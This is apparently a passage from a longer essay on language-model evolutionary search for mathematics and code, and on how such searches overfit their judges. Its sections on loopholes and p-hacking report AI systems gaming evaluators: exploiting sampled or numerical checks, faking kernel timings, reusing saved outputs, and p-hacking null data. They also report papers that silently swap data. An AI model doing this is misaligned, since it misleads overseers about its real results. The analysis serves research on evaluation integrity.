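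*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) outlines other ways AlphaEvolve can preserve variety. The system can divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. It can also use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and complexity and keeps only the best program in each cell. A long program that scores 2.50 on the circle problem would then survive alongside a short one that scores 2.63, as long as no program in its own cell did better. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, also adds a few programs from this grid to the prompt as inspiration, according to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026).

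### Search mode and generalizer mode

Generating a program with a language model takes far more computation than checking a single packing or network. AlphaEvolve's search mode therefore evolves programs that are themselves search methods. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and its score is the score of that object. One call to the language model can thus lead to millions of quick trials.

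A new program in this mode starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. Programs that explore widely may do well early on, and those that make fine adjustments later. Often, several specialised programs produce the final object in succession. Georgiev and colleagues accept that this makes the search hard to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the object it produces.

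In generalizer mode, a program must solve the problem for any size n, and its score is its average performance over many values of n. This scoring applies part of the fourth test of a real insight, because a program that works for only a few sizes will have a poor average. However, the average can hide weaknesses at particular sizes. In a problem about overlapping thin triangles to cover as little area as possible, one evolved program did well when the number of triangles was a power of two, such as 32, but worse when the number was slightly higher. The researchers noticed these jumps in a graph and changed the prompt to reduce them.

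### Why programs favour simple structure

Suppose the goal is to link 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any closed loops of three or four lines. There are 1,225 possible lines, so there are about 10^369 possible networks. A search that adds or removes one line at a time is likely to end at an irregular network that no single change can improve. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular, and a short program can generate it.

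Most irregular networks have no description much shorter than a list of their lines, so a search over short programs rarely produces them. Many programs can also generate the same regular network, so the search can find it in more than one way. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching over programs therefore favors simplicity and structure.

That preference helps only if the answer is simple. The best known packing of 26 circles is irregular, and no short formula gives the 78 numbers that specify it. Search mode can still work on such problems, because a short program can search for an object that would take a long program to describe directly.

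Some of the apparent preference for structure comes from the language model's knowledge. The researchers tested AlphaEvolve on the Hausdorff–Young inequality, whose extreme case was already known to be a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve immediately or after one or two rounds. An ordinary numerical optimiser would have returned a long list of heights that approximated the curve without identifying it. Cumulative selection contributed little here, because the model had apparently recognised the problem.

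### When no score leads to the answer

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve excels when a smooth score can guide it towards the answer and sometimes struggles otherwise. People can sometimes design such a score. For example, one problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. If the evaluator only counted the cylinders that touch, two that almost touched would score no better than two that were far apart. The researchers instead based the score on the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful.

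Other goals are harder to grade. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes using OpenEvolve to look for bijections, which are rules that pair the members of two sets one to one. Each program's score combined test results with a language model's assessment of the program. The paper points out that most earlier successes had involved improving a number.

Proofs are an extreme case, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) created a graded score by having a cheap language model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. They converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and used the ratings to choose which attempts to develop further. Their full system, which also had access to a separate theorem prover called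 AlphaProof, solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems they tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem.

The ratings could be misleading. In a sample of problems that the system had failed to solve, the researchers found that the top-rated attempts often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Several relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Lean would never have accepted these proofs as complete, but the search may have wasted a lot of effort developing them.

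The researchers then tried a much simpler agent on the nine solved problems. They gave it 100 independent attempts at each, with no shared population and no ratings. In each attempt, a language model revised a proof in response to Lean's error messages and left notes for its next session. This agent also solved all nine. The full system cost between a half and a fifth as much as the simpler agent on two of the problems, but about twice as much on the others.

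This comparison favours the full system, because it leaves out any problems that only the simple agent could have solved. It still suggests that Lean's feedback mattered more than competition between attempts. It doesn't show that rounds are unnecessary, since the simple agent also worked in rounds, guided by an exact checker. The language model mattered too, as versions of the simple agent with smaller models solved none of the problems.

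Gideoni and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve. This slightly overstates the result, because Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the simple method with a system inspired by AlphaEvolve, not AlphaEvolve itself, and the elaborate system still did better on the hardest problems.

### Simple methods on nine problems

Gideoni and colleagues ran their own comparison on nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve work. They gave each method a language-model budget of $20 per problem and a prompt with little expert knowledge. Within that budget, ShinkaEvolve produced 500 to 800 programs, the simple search in rounds about 1,200, and independent sampling about 2,000. The table also gives AlphaEvolve's published results.

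| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Simple rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
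| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances among 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Simple rounds won on four, tied on the same two and lost on three. The researchers had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have changed some of these results. The evidence shows that the simple methods were competitive, but not that they were better. They were faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

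The success of simple rounds is surprising because the method picks parents at random from the earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. The language model can see the scores, though, and may imitate the better programs. One likely explanation is that many of the programs run searches of their own. In its five minutes, a program can make a huge number of small adjustments to a packing and keep those that help. Much of the cumulative selection then happens inside the program, so the outer search only has to find a good optimiser.

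The kissing problem is the clearest exception to the good results. It asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11. AlphaEvolve raised the 11-dimensional record from 592 to 593, whereas both simple methods reached only 438. Language models often first try to write out an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, so Gideoni and colleagues expect repeated improvement to help on such problems.

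However, ShinkaEvolve also improves programs in rounds, and it reached only 402. AlphaEvolve had more expert knowledge and probably a much larger budget, and either could explain its lead. For example, a search that started from a known arrangement of 592 spheres would need to add only one more. The result shows that $20 of simple sampling can fall far short of the record, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's selection procedure caused its lead.

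Repeated rounds seem to matter more when programs rarely work the first time. The researchers also entered both simple methods in ten machine-learning competitions, where new programs almost always failed on some detail of the data, so they had to add a debugging step to both. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in two of the ten, while simple rounds did so in six.

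### Changing the search space

Every method in the table reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, which suggested that they had all reached the same limit. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. For allowed functions, the product of these two distances cannot fall below a certain constant, whose exact value is unknown. Any allowed function gives an upper bound on the constant, so the goal is to find one with a small product.

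AlphaEvolve's original formulation considered only functions built from the first four members of a family of polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues allowed the first eight and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. Searching the old space had lowered the earlier bound of 0.3523 by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039.

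Restricting the search space, by contrast, made all three methods do equally badly. When the researchers limited the functions in Erdős's minimum overlap problem to ten steps, every method reached 0.3824 instead of about 0.381. They also limited the radii in the circle problem to 0.1, although good packings include circles with radii of about 0.13. All three methods again reached the same sum, which the paper gives as 2.514. This may be a misprint for 2.541, because five rows of five circles plus one small circle give that sum.

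The bound of 0.3482 was not a record. Georgiev and colleagues had already reached 0.3216 with AlphaEvolve, using a different family of polynomials and searching over the points where the function touches zero. Other mathematicians had announced a bound of 0.3102, apparently using a kind of function that this setup could not produce. These results strengthen the case for reformulation, because people made the largest gains by changing which functions a search could consider, and even an accurate judge can select only from those functions.

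### When elaborate searches do better

The success of simple methods has made the results of elaborate searches harder to take at face value. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) cites that success as a reason to compare a new system with random search and with genetic algorithms that use no language model. Elaborate systems can still differ clearly from one another. In tests with equal budgets by Assumpção and colleagues, CodeEvolve beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. After testing CodeEvolve with parts removed, they concluded that its best results came from the parts working together rather than from any single one.

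Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested another system, *TurboEvolve*, on eight tasks with two language models, running each method five times. At equal cost, TurboEvolve's best score was the highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model. The main comparison was with OpenEvolve and two other elaborate systems, so it doesn't show whether a simple method would have done as well.

One of the control experiments is more informative. TurboEvolve asks the language model for several distinct programs in a single reply, while in the control the model wrote them in separate calls with the same context. After nearly 800 programs each, TurboEvolve averaged 0.331 on the uncertainty inequality and the control averaged 0.347, where lower is better. Both used the same judge, so the advantage probably came from the generator, which can avoid repeating programs when it can see the ones it has just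 written.

### Learning which candidates to test

AlphaEvolve's population preserves good programs, but a search can also learn from bad ones. Testing a scientific proposal can be slow and expensive, so Xu and colleagues trained a language model to screen proposals before testing. The training set contained 40,733 proposals for their 12 scientific tasks, along with the measured result of each. During training, the model scored pairs consisting of one proposal from the top 5% by utility and one from the rest. Its penalty for each pair was

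log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))),

where s_i is its score for the top proposal and s_j is its score for the other one. Scoring the top proposal 2 points higher gives a penalty of 0.13, and scoring it 2 points lower gives a penalty of 2.13. The model therefore learns to keep the best proposals out of the discard pile, and does not have to predict exactly how well each one will work.

The researchers then used the screener on 5,783 other proposals for the same tasks. When it discarded half of them, it kept 82% of the top 5% by utility and 79% of the top 5% by creativity, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random. From 1,000 proposals, it would keep 500, including about 41 of the 50 with the highest utility. Finding one of these would then take about 12 tests on average instead of 20, but the other nine would be lost. The screener also kept more top proposals than language models that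 were simply prompted to judge them, including one given the results of four similar proposals.

This saving depends on extensive earlier testing, since the training set contained an average of about 3,400 tested proposals per task. The screener therefore suits a problem that researchers expect to work on for a long time. The experiment doesn't show whether the screener would help with a new problem, which has no earlier results to train on.

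To separate the effects of the screener and of limiting task information, the researchers ran SimpleTES, an existing search system that works in rounds, with neither addition, with each alone, and with both. One task was to rank genes by how strongly their activity varies across a tissue, and the other was to find a formula for predicting how well a language model will learn. Each addition improved the final score on both tasks, and using both worked best. On the gene task, limiting information mainly raised the final score, while the screener mainly reduced the number of tests needed to reach a good score.

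With both additions, the score rose from 0.906 to 0.918 on the gene task and from 0.940 to 0.967 on the formula task. These gains are modest, but the full version also beat the original system on the three other tasks where the researchers compared the two. They tested each addition alone only on the gene and formula tasks. The number of tests includes only those run during the search, not the thousands that supplied the screener's training data.

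### When each draft changes the standard

A screener trained on past results is useful only if the criteria for success stay the same. Gabora thinks they usually change in creative work, because each attempt changes what the creator is looking for. Her dispute with Simonton centres on Picasso's 45 numbered and dated sketches for *Guernica*.

Simonton separated the figures in the sketches into 79 images and asked people to rank them by progress towards the finished painting. Their rankings agreed closely and implied that Picasso had not progressed steadily. In one sketch, for example, a mother carries her dead child up a ladder, an idea that Picasso later dropped. Simonton took such false starts as evidence of blind variation and selection.

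Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, replies that selection requires competing candidates to be judged by the same test. Drawing the mother on the ladder would have changed Picasso's idea of the whole painting, and so how he judged the next sketch. He might not have thought of the next sketch without it. On this view, the sketches were stages in one developing idea, and a sketch that looked like a step backwards could still have advanced his thinking.

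Simonton answered an earlier version of this objection in 2007. He pointed out that a new sketch does not eliminate an old one, so an artist can accumulate sketches and choose among them later, and the sketches accurately record earlier ideas. Gabora responds that the artist will see an old sketch differently after what has happened since. She imagines a designer who gets stuck on a chair design and goes home to throw beanbags to a baby. The next day, the same drawing makes the designer think of a chair that moulds itself to the body.

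Simonton's reply explains how Picasso could have made a final choice by laying out all the sketches and judging them by one standard. It doesn't explain how that standard developed, or why the later sketches took the form they did. But Gabora's requirements for selection are too strict. She thinks selection is ruled out if an idea's form depends on an earlier idea. In the simple phrase search, each string also comes from the one before, but selection still explains the result because the target never changes.

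Changing standards do not always rule out selection either. A rare colour pattern can protect prey until it becomes common and predators learn to look for it. The pattern's success then changes the test that later animals face, but biologists still call this natural selection. Gabora accepts that the conditions of selection always change to some extent, and her objection is most convincing when each new candidate changes them a great deal.

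The objection doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling of circle packings, because the same script measures every candidate. It has little force against simple rounds, where earlier programs influence later ones but the script stays the same. It applies in part to AlphaEvolve's search mode, where a program's score depends on how much it can improve the best object found so far. A program that would have done well at the start might fail later, so scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, although a fixed measure still ranks the objects that the programs find. The Elo ratings of unfinished proofs likewise depend on the other attempts in the population, but Lean's standard for a complete proof never changes.

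Gabora's account fits best when people revise the problem between searches. After Gideoni and colleagues saw every method stop at 0.3521, they changed the set of functions that the next search could consider. The bounds of 0.3521 and 0.3482 are still comparable because both apply to the same constant. Selection among the old candidates could not have produced the new search space. The researchers created it by using the results to rethink the problem, much as Gabora thinks Picasso used his sketches.

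## How a search overfits its own test

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates also keeps those that its judge overrates. If scores rise for this reason, and not because the candidates get closer to the target, the search is overfitting its judge. The score can be noisy, so that the same candidate gets a different number each time. It may also have a loophole that gives a bad candidate the same undeserved score every time, or it may measure the wrong thing, so that even a perfect measurement rewards something nobody wanted. Measuring again reduces noise but doesn't fix a loophole or a wrong measure.

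### The winner's curse

Suppose a search produces 50 candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's scores add an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16 points. The best of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be about 7.1 points better than average.

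Quality accounts for only one of the ten units of variance. On average, therefore, only a tenth of a candidate's lead is real:

expected true lead = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²) × apparent lead,

where σ_q is the spread of true quality and σ_e is the spread of the error. The winner is really about 0.7 points above average, and the other 6.4 points are luck. The search has also missed most of the improvement on offer, because the truly best of 50 candidates is about 2.25 points above average.

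With 10,000 candidates, the winner appears to be 12.2 points above average but is only 1.2 points above. Selection still helps a little when errors are of this kind, but the winner's score is now exaggerated by 11 points, up from 6.4. This problem is milder than the tail competition described earlier, where extra candidates can make the choice itself worse.

Averaging several scores per candidate reduces the error, but doing this only for the finalists takes fewer measurements. If the judge scores all 50 candidates once and then scores the top ten another 30 times each, the winner's true lead rises to about 1.7 points with 350 measurements. Scoring all 50 candidates 30 times would raise it to about 2.0 but would take 1,500 measurements. The winner's new average still slightly overstates its quality, because the selector uses the new scores to choose among the ten finalists. An unbiased figure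 requires another set of measurements on the winner alone.

### Scaffolds chosen for lucky runs

The AIME scaffolds described earlier fit this calculation well. Testing one scaffold typically costs between $1 and $10, so researchers usually test few designs on few questions. Gideoni and colleagues limited independent sampling to 50 scaffolds. ShinkaEvolve tested about 60, and ADAS, an older system for designing scaffolds, ran up to 90 evaluations.

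The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's score to 0.5 percentage points would take more than 60 attempts per question. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 points with the three attempts per question that the searches used. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would therefore score about 5 points above its true accuracy. An error of this size could explain why the winning scaffolds lost more accuracy on the 2025 questions than a plain majority vote did.

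Noise also created a false ranking of the search methods. With three attempts per question, independent sampling seemed to have found a better scaffold than ShinkaEvolve had. With ten attempts, the lead disappeared, and a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had an estimated 0.49 probability of beating a run of the other scaffold.

Gideoni and colleagues then tested the independently sampled scaffolds in two stages, with more thorough tests for the top fifth. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every scaffold that thoroughly. They also compared finalists by how often a run of one would beat a run of each of the others, because a rare fluke can raise an average. A scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time averages 20.8%, but it usually loses to one that always scores 20%. The procedure found a scaffold that was better than any from the earlier searches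 and performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Researchers face the winner's curse when they try several analyses and report the most impressive one. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result significant if its p-value is at most 0.05. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on data with no effects has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Reporting only that result is a form of p-hacking.

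In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether AI agents do this. They simulated 2,000-participant trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants to include and the statistical model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. GPT-6-Luna did so on 97 of 99 datasets.

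The researchers then ran Luna's programs on new simulated data, again with no effects, and got significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The individual tests were therefore sound, and the false findings came from choosing among them. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured at two times. Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one significant result 60% of the time, and reaching 98% would take about 76 tests, so the agent's other choices must have raised the rate a lot.

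An agent can select this way even when it tries not to. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna limited itself at the start to six outcomes, ran the same analysis on each, and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.012. When the researchers repeated the process on parts of the data, Luna chose that analysis 2.42 times as often if its result looked at least as strong as it had originally. Allowing for this selection raises the p-value only to about 0.03, which does not by itself overturn the finding.

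Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate whole research projects. Machine learning researchers normally use validation data to choose between methods and save the test data for a final measurement. In both systems, however, the function that picked the best run had access to the test results.

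To find out whether this mattered, Luo and colleagues took five runs from each of 20 projects, whose scores ranked them in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of only the test scores, so that the best run in training and validation had the worst test score. A selector that ignored the test data would have made the same choices as before.

| System | Run chosen | Original results | Test results reversed |
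|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The experiment shows that test results influenced the choice, but not that they greatly inflated the systems' published scores. The test set had 10,000 examples, so chance would make the best of five equally good runs look only about 0.6 percentage points too accurate. The same selector would inflate scores far more with a test set of 100 examples.

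Replacing the supplied data produced much larger errors. In another experiment, the researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, so no method could be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively, on the test data. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In those runs it had used only a subset of the supplied data or had substituted data it generated itself, and its finished papers did not always mention such changes.

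Pressure to confirm a hypothesis can change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates much, because the agent can choose which estimates to rely on. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two coding agents were told to look for the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. Both changes were within the margin of error, but the first agent still reversed its overall verdict on the hypothesis.

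### Loopholes in the checker

Many mathematical problems require a function never to be negative. A computer cannot check infinitely many points one by one, so an evaluator may test only a sample. Suppose it tests a function between 0 and 1 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at every tested point, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Testing more points does not solve the problem, because a wave with a higher frequency can be positive at all of those too.

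Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit checks of this kind. The first problem they tried was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total size. The evaluator estimated the overlaps numerically. AlphaEvolve always settled on a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, and so got impossibly high scores. These scores are easy to recognise as false because mathematicians had already proved that the true value cannot exceed 0.411. Without a known limit, a false score could be mistaken for a record.

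The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The overlap then changes linearly between shifts that are whole numbers of steps, so its lowest value must occur at one of those shifts. Checking that finite list of shifts gives an exact answer.

Loopholes have also inflated claims about software. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed that these kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than standard code, but outside testers could not confirm the speeds. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit had let the system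 avoid the correctness check.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, explains how an exploit like this could work in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. The checker ran a correct reference program and then the kernel under test. The kernel's output could be given the same memory the reference program had used, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass, because the reference program had already filled in the rest. Running the tested kernel first prevented this.

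Even with a working checker, a badly designed task can make a kernel look impressive. In a later Sakana AI paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that their new system's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when they excluded flawed tasks. One kernel ran 124 times faster than the reference. Its task included softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the share was always 1, and the kernel simply used that value. The output was correct, but the speedup would not carry over to longer lists.

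Some loopholes are in the timing. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was using less precise numbers than the task required. In 134 cases the program replaced the timing functions to report falsely short times, and in 100 it moved work to a part of the chip that the timer did not record. Another 67 saved the correct output during the correctness check and reused it during the timing test.

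A kernel that reuses a saved answer would pass the same check every time, so rerunning the check would not expose it. A better safeguard is to keep some realistic tasks hidden from the agent and compare its scores on the visible and hidden tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes such a test for kernels and other algorithms. The hidden tasks need a sound scorer too. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) had many layers of checks, but for a time its scorer accepted evaluations that had skipped some required tests.

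### Campbell's law

Campbell also argued, in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was school tests, which can be a good guide to what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence. When teachers aim at high scores instead, they may drill pupils on likely questions, and the scores then become a worse guide.

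A test score normally reflects learning because learning is the usual way to get a good one. Selecting hard for high scores also favours any other way of getting them. People in a school usually respond to this pressure knowingly, but a search can find these other ways without anyone intending it. Campbell's own account of variation and selection explains why this happens. Selection keeps whatever meets the criterion, regardless of how it does so.

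Suppose a language model scores each research paper as the sum of its quality and its polish. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and polish has one of 3, the winner's-curse calculation applies unchanged. The highest-scoring of 50 papers scores 7.1 points above average but is only 0.7 points above average in quality. Unlike random error, the other 6.4 points remain when the same model rereads the paper, because they come from polish.

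### Automated reviewers

Language models tend to be generous reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. A Llama model used phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews, and human reviewers did so in 44 of 192. A judge misleads a search when it favours some papers for reasons unrelated to quality. Generosity alone does not, because adding one point to every paper leaves the ranking the same.

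Writing style is one such reason. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites recent evidence that paraphrasing a paper can substantially change the score a language model gives it. It also cites evidence that language proficiency and writing style can influence human reviewers, so replacing the model with a person might not remove the bias.

Automated judges may also favour machine-written text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models rated their own text more highly and preferred options that other language models had presented. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), each of three reviewer models gave machine-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. People then compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the machine-written paper, without knowing who had written which. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine-written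 one in 33.3%.

The human check is weaker than it looks. Two people judged each pair, so the percentages correspond to 17 judgements against ten, with three ties, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also risks the winner's curse, because even an unbiased but noisy reviewer would probably have overrated the machine-written paper in those pairs. The consistent preference across all the matched papers is better evidence that the models' ratings differ from people's, but it does not by itself show which are right.

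A search depends most on how well its judge ranks the very best candidates. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The models could broadly separate accepted papers from rejected ones, but OpenAI's model and Claude gave comparatively low ratings to papers accepted for oral presentation, which conferences usually reserve for a small share of papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which fully machine-written reviews gave ratings too closely bunched to separate good papers from weak ones. Such a judge may be useful for removing poor papers but unreliable for choosing the best of 1,000.

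### Fresh data and replayed searches

The simplest defence against a lucky result is to fix the analysis and then test it on data that played no part in choosing it. This protection weakens each time the researcher reuses the test set, because someone who tries another method after a disappointing result is now using that set to choose the method. Fresh data also cannot correct a wrong measure, since a reviewer that rewards polish will reward it in new papers too.

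Sometimes there is no fresh data, for example when the question concerns a historical event. For such cases, Gunsilius and colleagues propose replaying the agent. Their method draws many smaller samples from the original data and runs the agent's chosen analysis on each. It then splits the samples into two groups, those with a p-value at least as low as the original and those with a higher one, and reruns the agent from the start on samples from both. If the agent picks the same analysis much more often in the first group, its choice depended on the result.

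Let u be the original p-value, a₁ the share of reruns in the first group that choose the same analysis, and a₀ the share in the other group. The corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value stays the same. If u = 0.01 and the agent chooses the analysis in 10% of reruns in the first group but 0.3% in the second, the corrected p-value is about 0.25.

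In the simulated trials, this correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, with 640 reruns per original analysis. With fewer reruns, it also kept the rate to 5.9% on data from three real studies with no true treatment effect. But it made real effects harder to detect. When the researchers gave the programme a modest effect on employment, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the replay method found a significant effect 49% of the time. The agents' chosen analyses found one 68% of the time when run on new datasets of the same size, so collecting new data is better when possible.

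The method also assumes that the agent selects much the same way on small samples as on the full data. In 19 of the 99 trials without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a corrected p-value. The method doesn't account for selection by a person who sees a dull result, rewrites the prompt and tries again.

### Disclosing the attempts

If researchers report how many analyses they tried, they can correct for the search. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.04 after 20 tests. This works if the researcher fixed the list of tests in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes applied such corrections, but to a list of analyses they had chosen after looking at the data. The corrections therefore did not remove the bias.

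*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can abuse, including the model version, the number of samples and the measure of success. Preregistration means publicly committing to these choices before running a study. But a study of a language model may take only minutes, so a researcher could run it first and register the successful version afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests preregistering a study for the next model, which the researcher can't have tried yet.

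A complete record of the search is more informative than a stated number of attempts. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of fault in automated research, including selection after seeing the results. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. It still flagged 30% of the cases that did not have the fault in question, so a person would have to check what it flags.

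### Many sizes and exact proofs

AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode also guards against programs that succeed only because of a quirk in one case. Georgiev and colleagues used it on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They worked in spaces whose coordinates come from a finite number system with a prime number of elements, and scored each program across many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and it gives slightly smaller sets than the best previously known.

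No finite list of successes proves a general rule. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Small cases can also be unrepresentative. In one problem, AlphaEvolve slightly improved a published construction with tricks that happened to work well for small primes.

A proof covers all the cases. For three-dimensional Kakeya sets, an AI system called Deep Think derived a formula for their size and proved it. The researchers compared the formula with sizes they had computed for several primes, and AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand. Exact checking is even harder to get for much ordinary software. *CompoundingKernel*'s developers looked for a tool to formally verify their kernels, and the best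 candidate covered only about 16% of the problems.

Proof also has a limit that a better checker can't remove. Li (2026) points out in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that passing a proof checker supports only the claim that a candidate meets the stated constraints. If someone states the theorem wrongly, even a sound checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, but asks for a proof that, for every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2. This statement doesn't require p and q to be different, so a proof can use the same prime twice, for a difference of 0. The theorem then follows immediately from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would rightly accept the proof, even though it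 doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

Such mistakes matter more in large searches. Suppose a team writes 1,000 open problems in Lean and accidentally misstates 20 of them in ways that make them easy to prove. If a system proves all 20 and 1% of the correctly stated problems, it will produce about 30 accepted proofs, two-thirds of them for the wrong theorem. An expert should therefore read the statement of every solved problem, which is usually much shorter than the proof. It also helps to have a second person write the statement independently, or to look for a trivial proof before the search begins.

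## Dividing the credit between generator and selector

The French poet Paul Valéry wrote that "It takes two to invent anything." One makes up combinations, and the other recognises and chooses the ones that matter. He thought that what people call genius is mostly the chooser's readiness to see the value of a combination, and much less the work of producing it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard quoted the remark in a book on mathematical invention, next to Poincaré's similar view that to invent is to choose. In a collection edited by Berranger, *Évolutions/Révolutions des valeurs critiques (1860-1940)* (2015), the literary scholar Jean-Pierre Bertrand traces Valéry's remark to his essay "Difficulté de définir la simulation", published in the *Nouvelle Revue Française*.

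Valéry's generator and selector could be parts of one person, which makes his claim hard to test. In the search for circle packings, the generator is a language model and the selector is a script, so researchers can replace either one and measure what changes.

### Warrant and content

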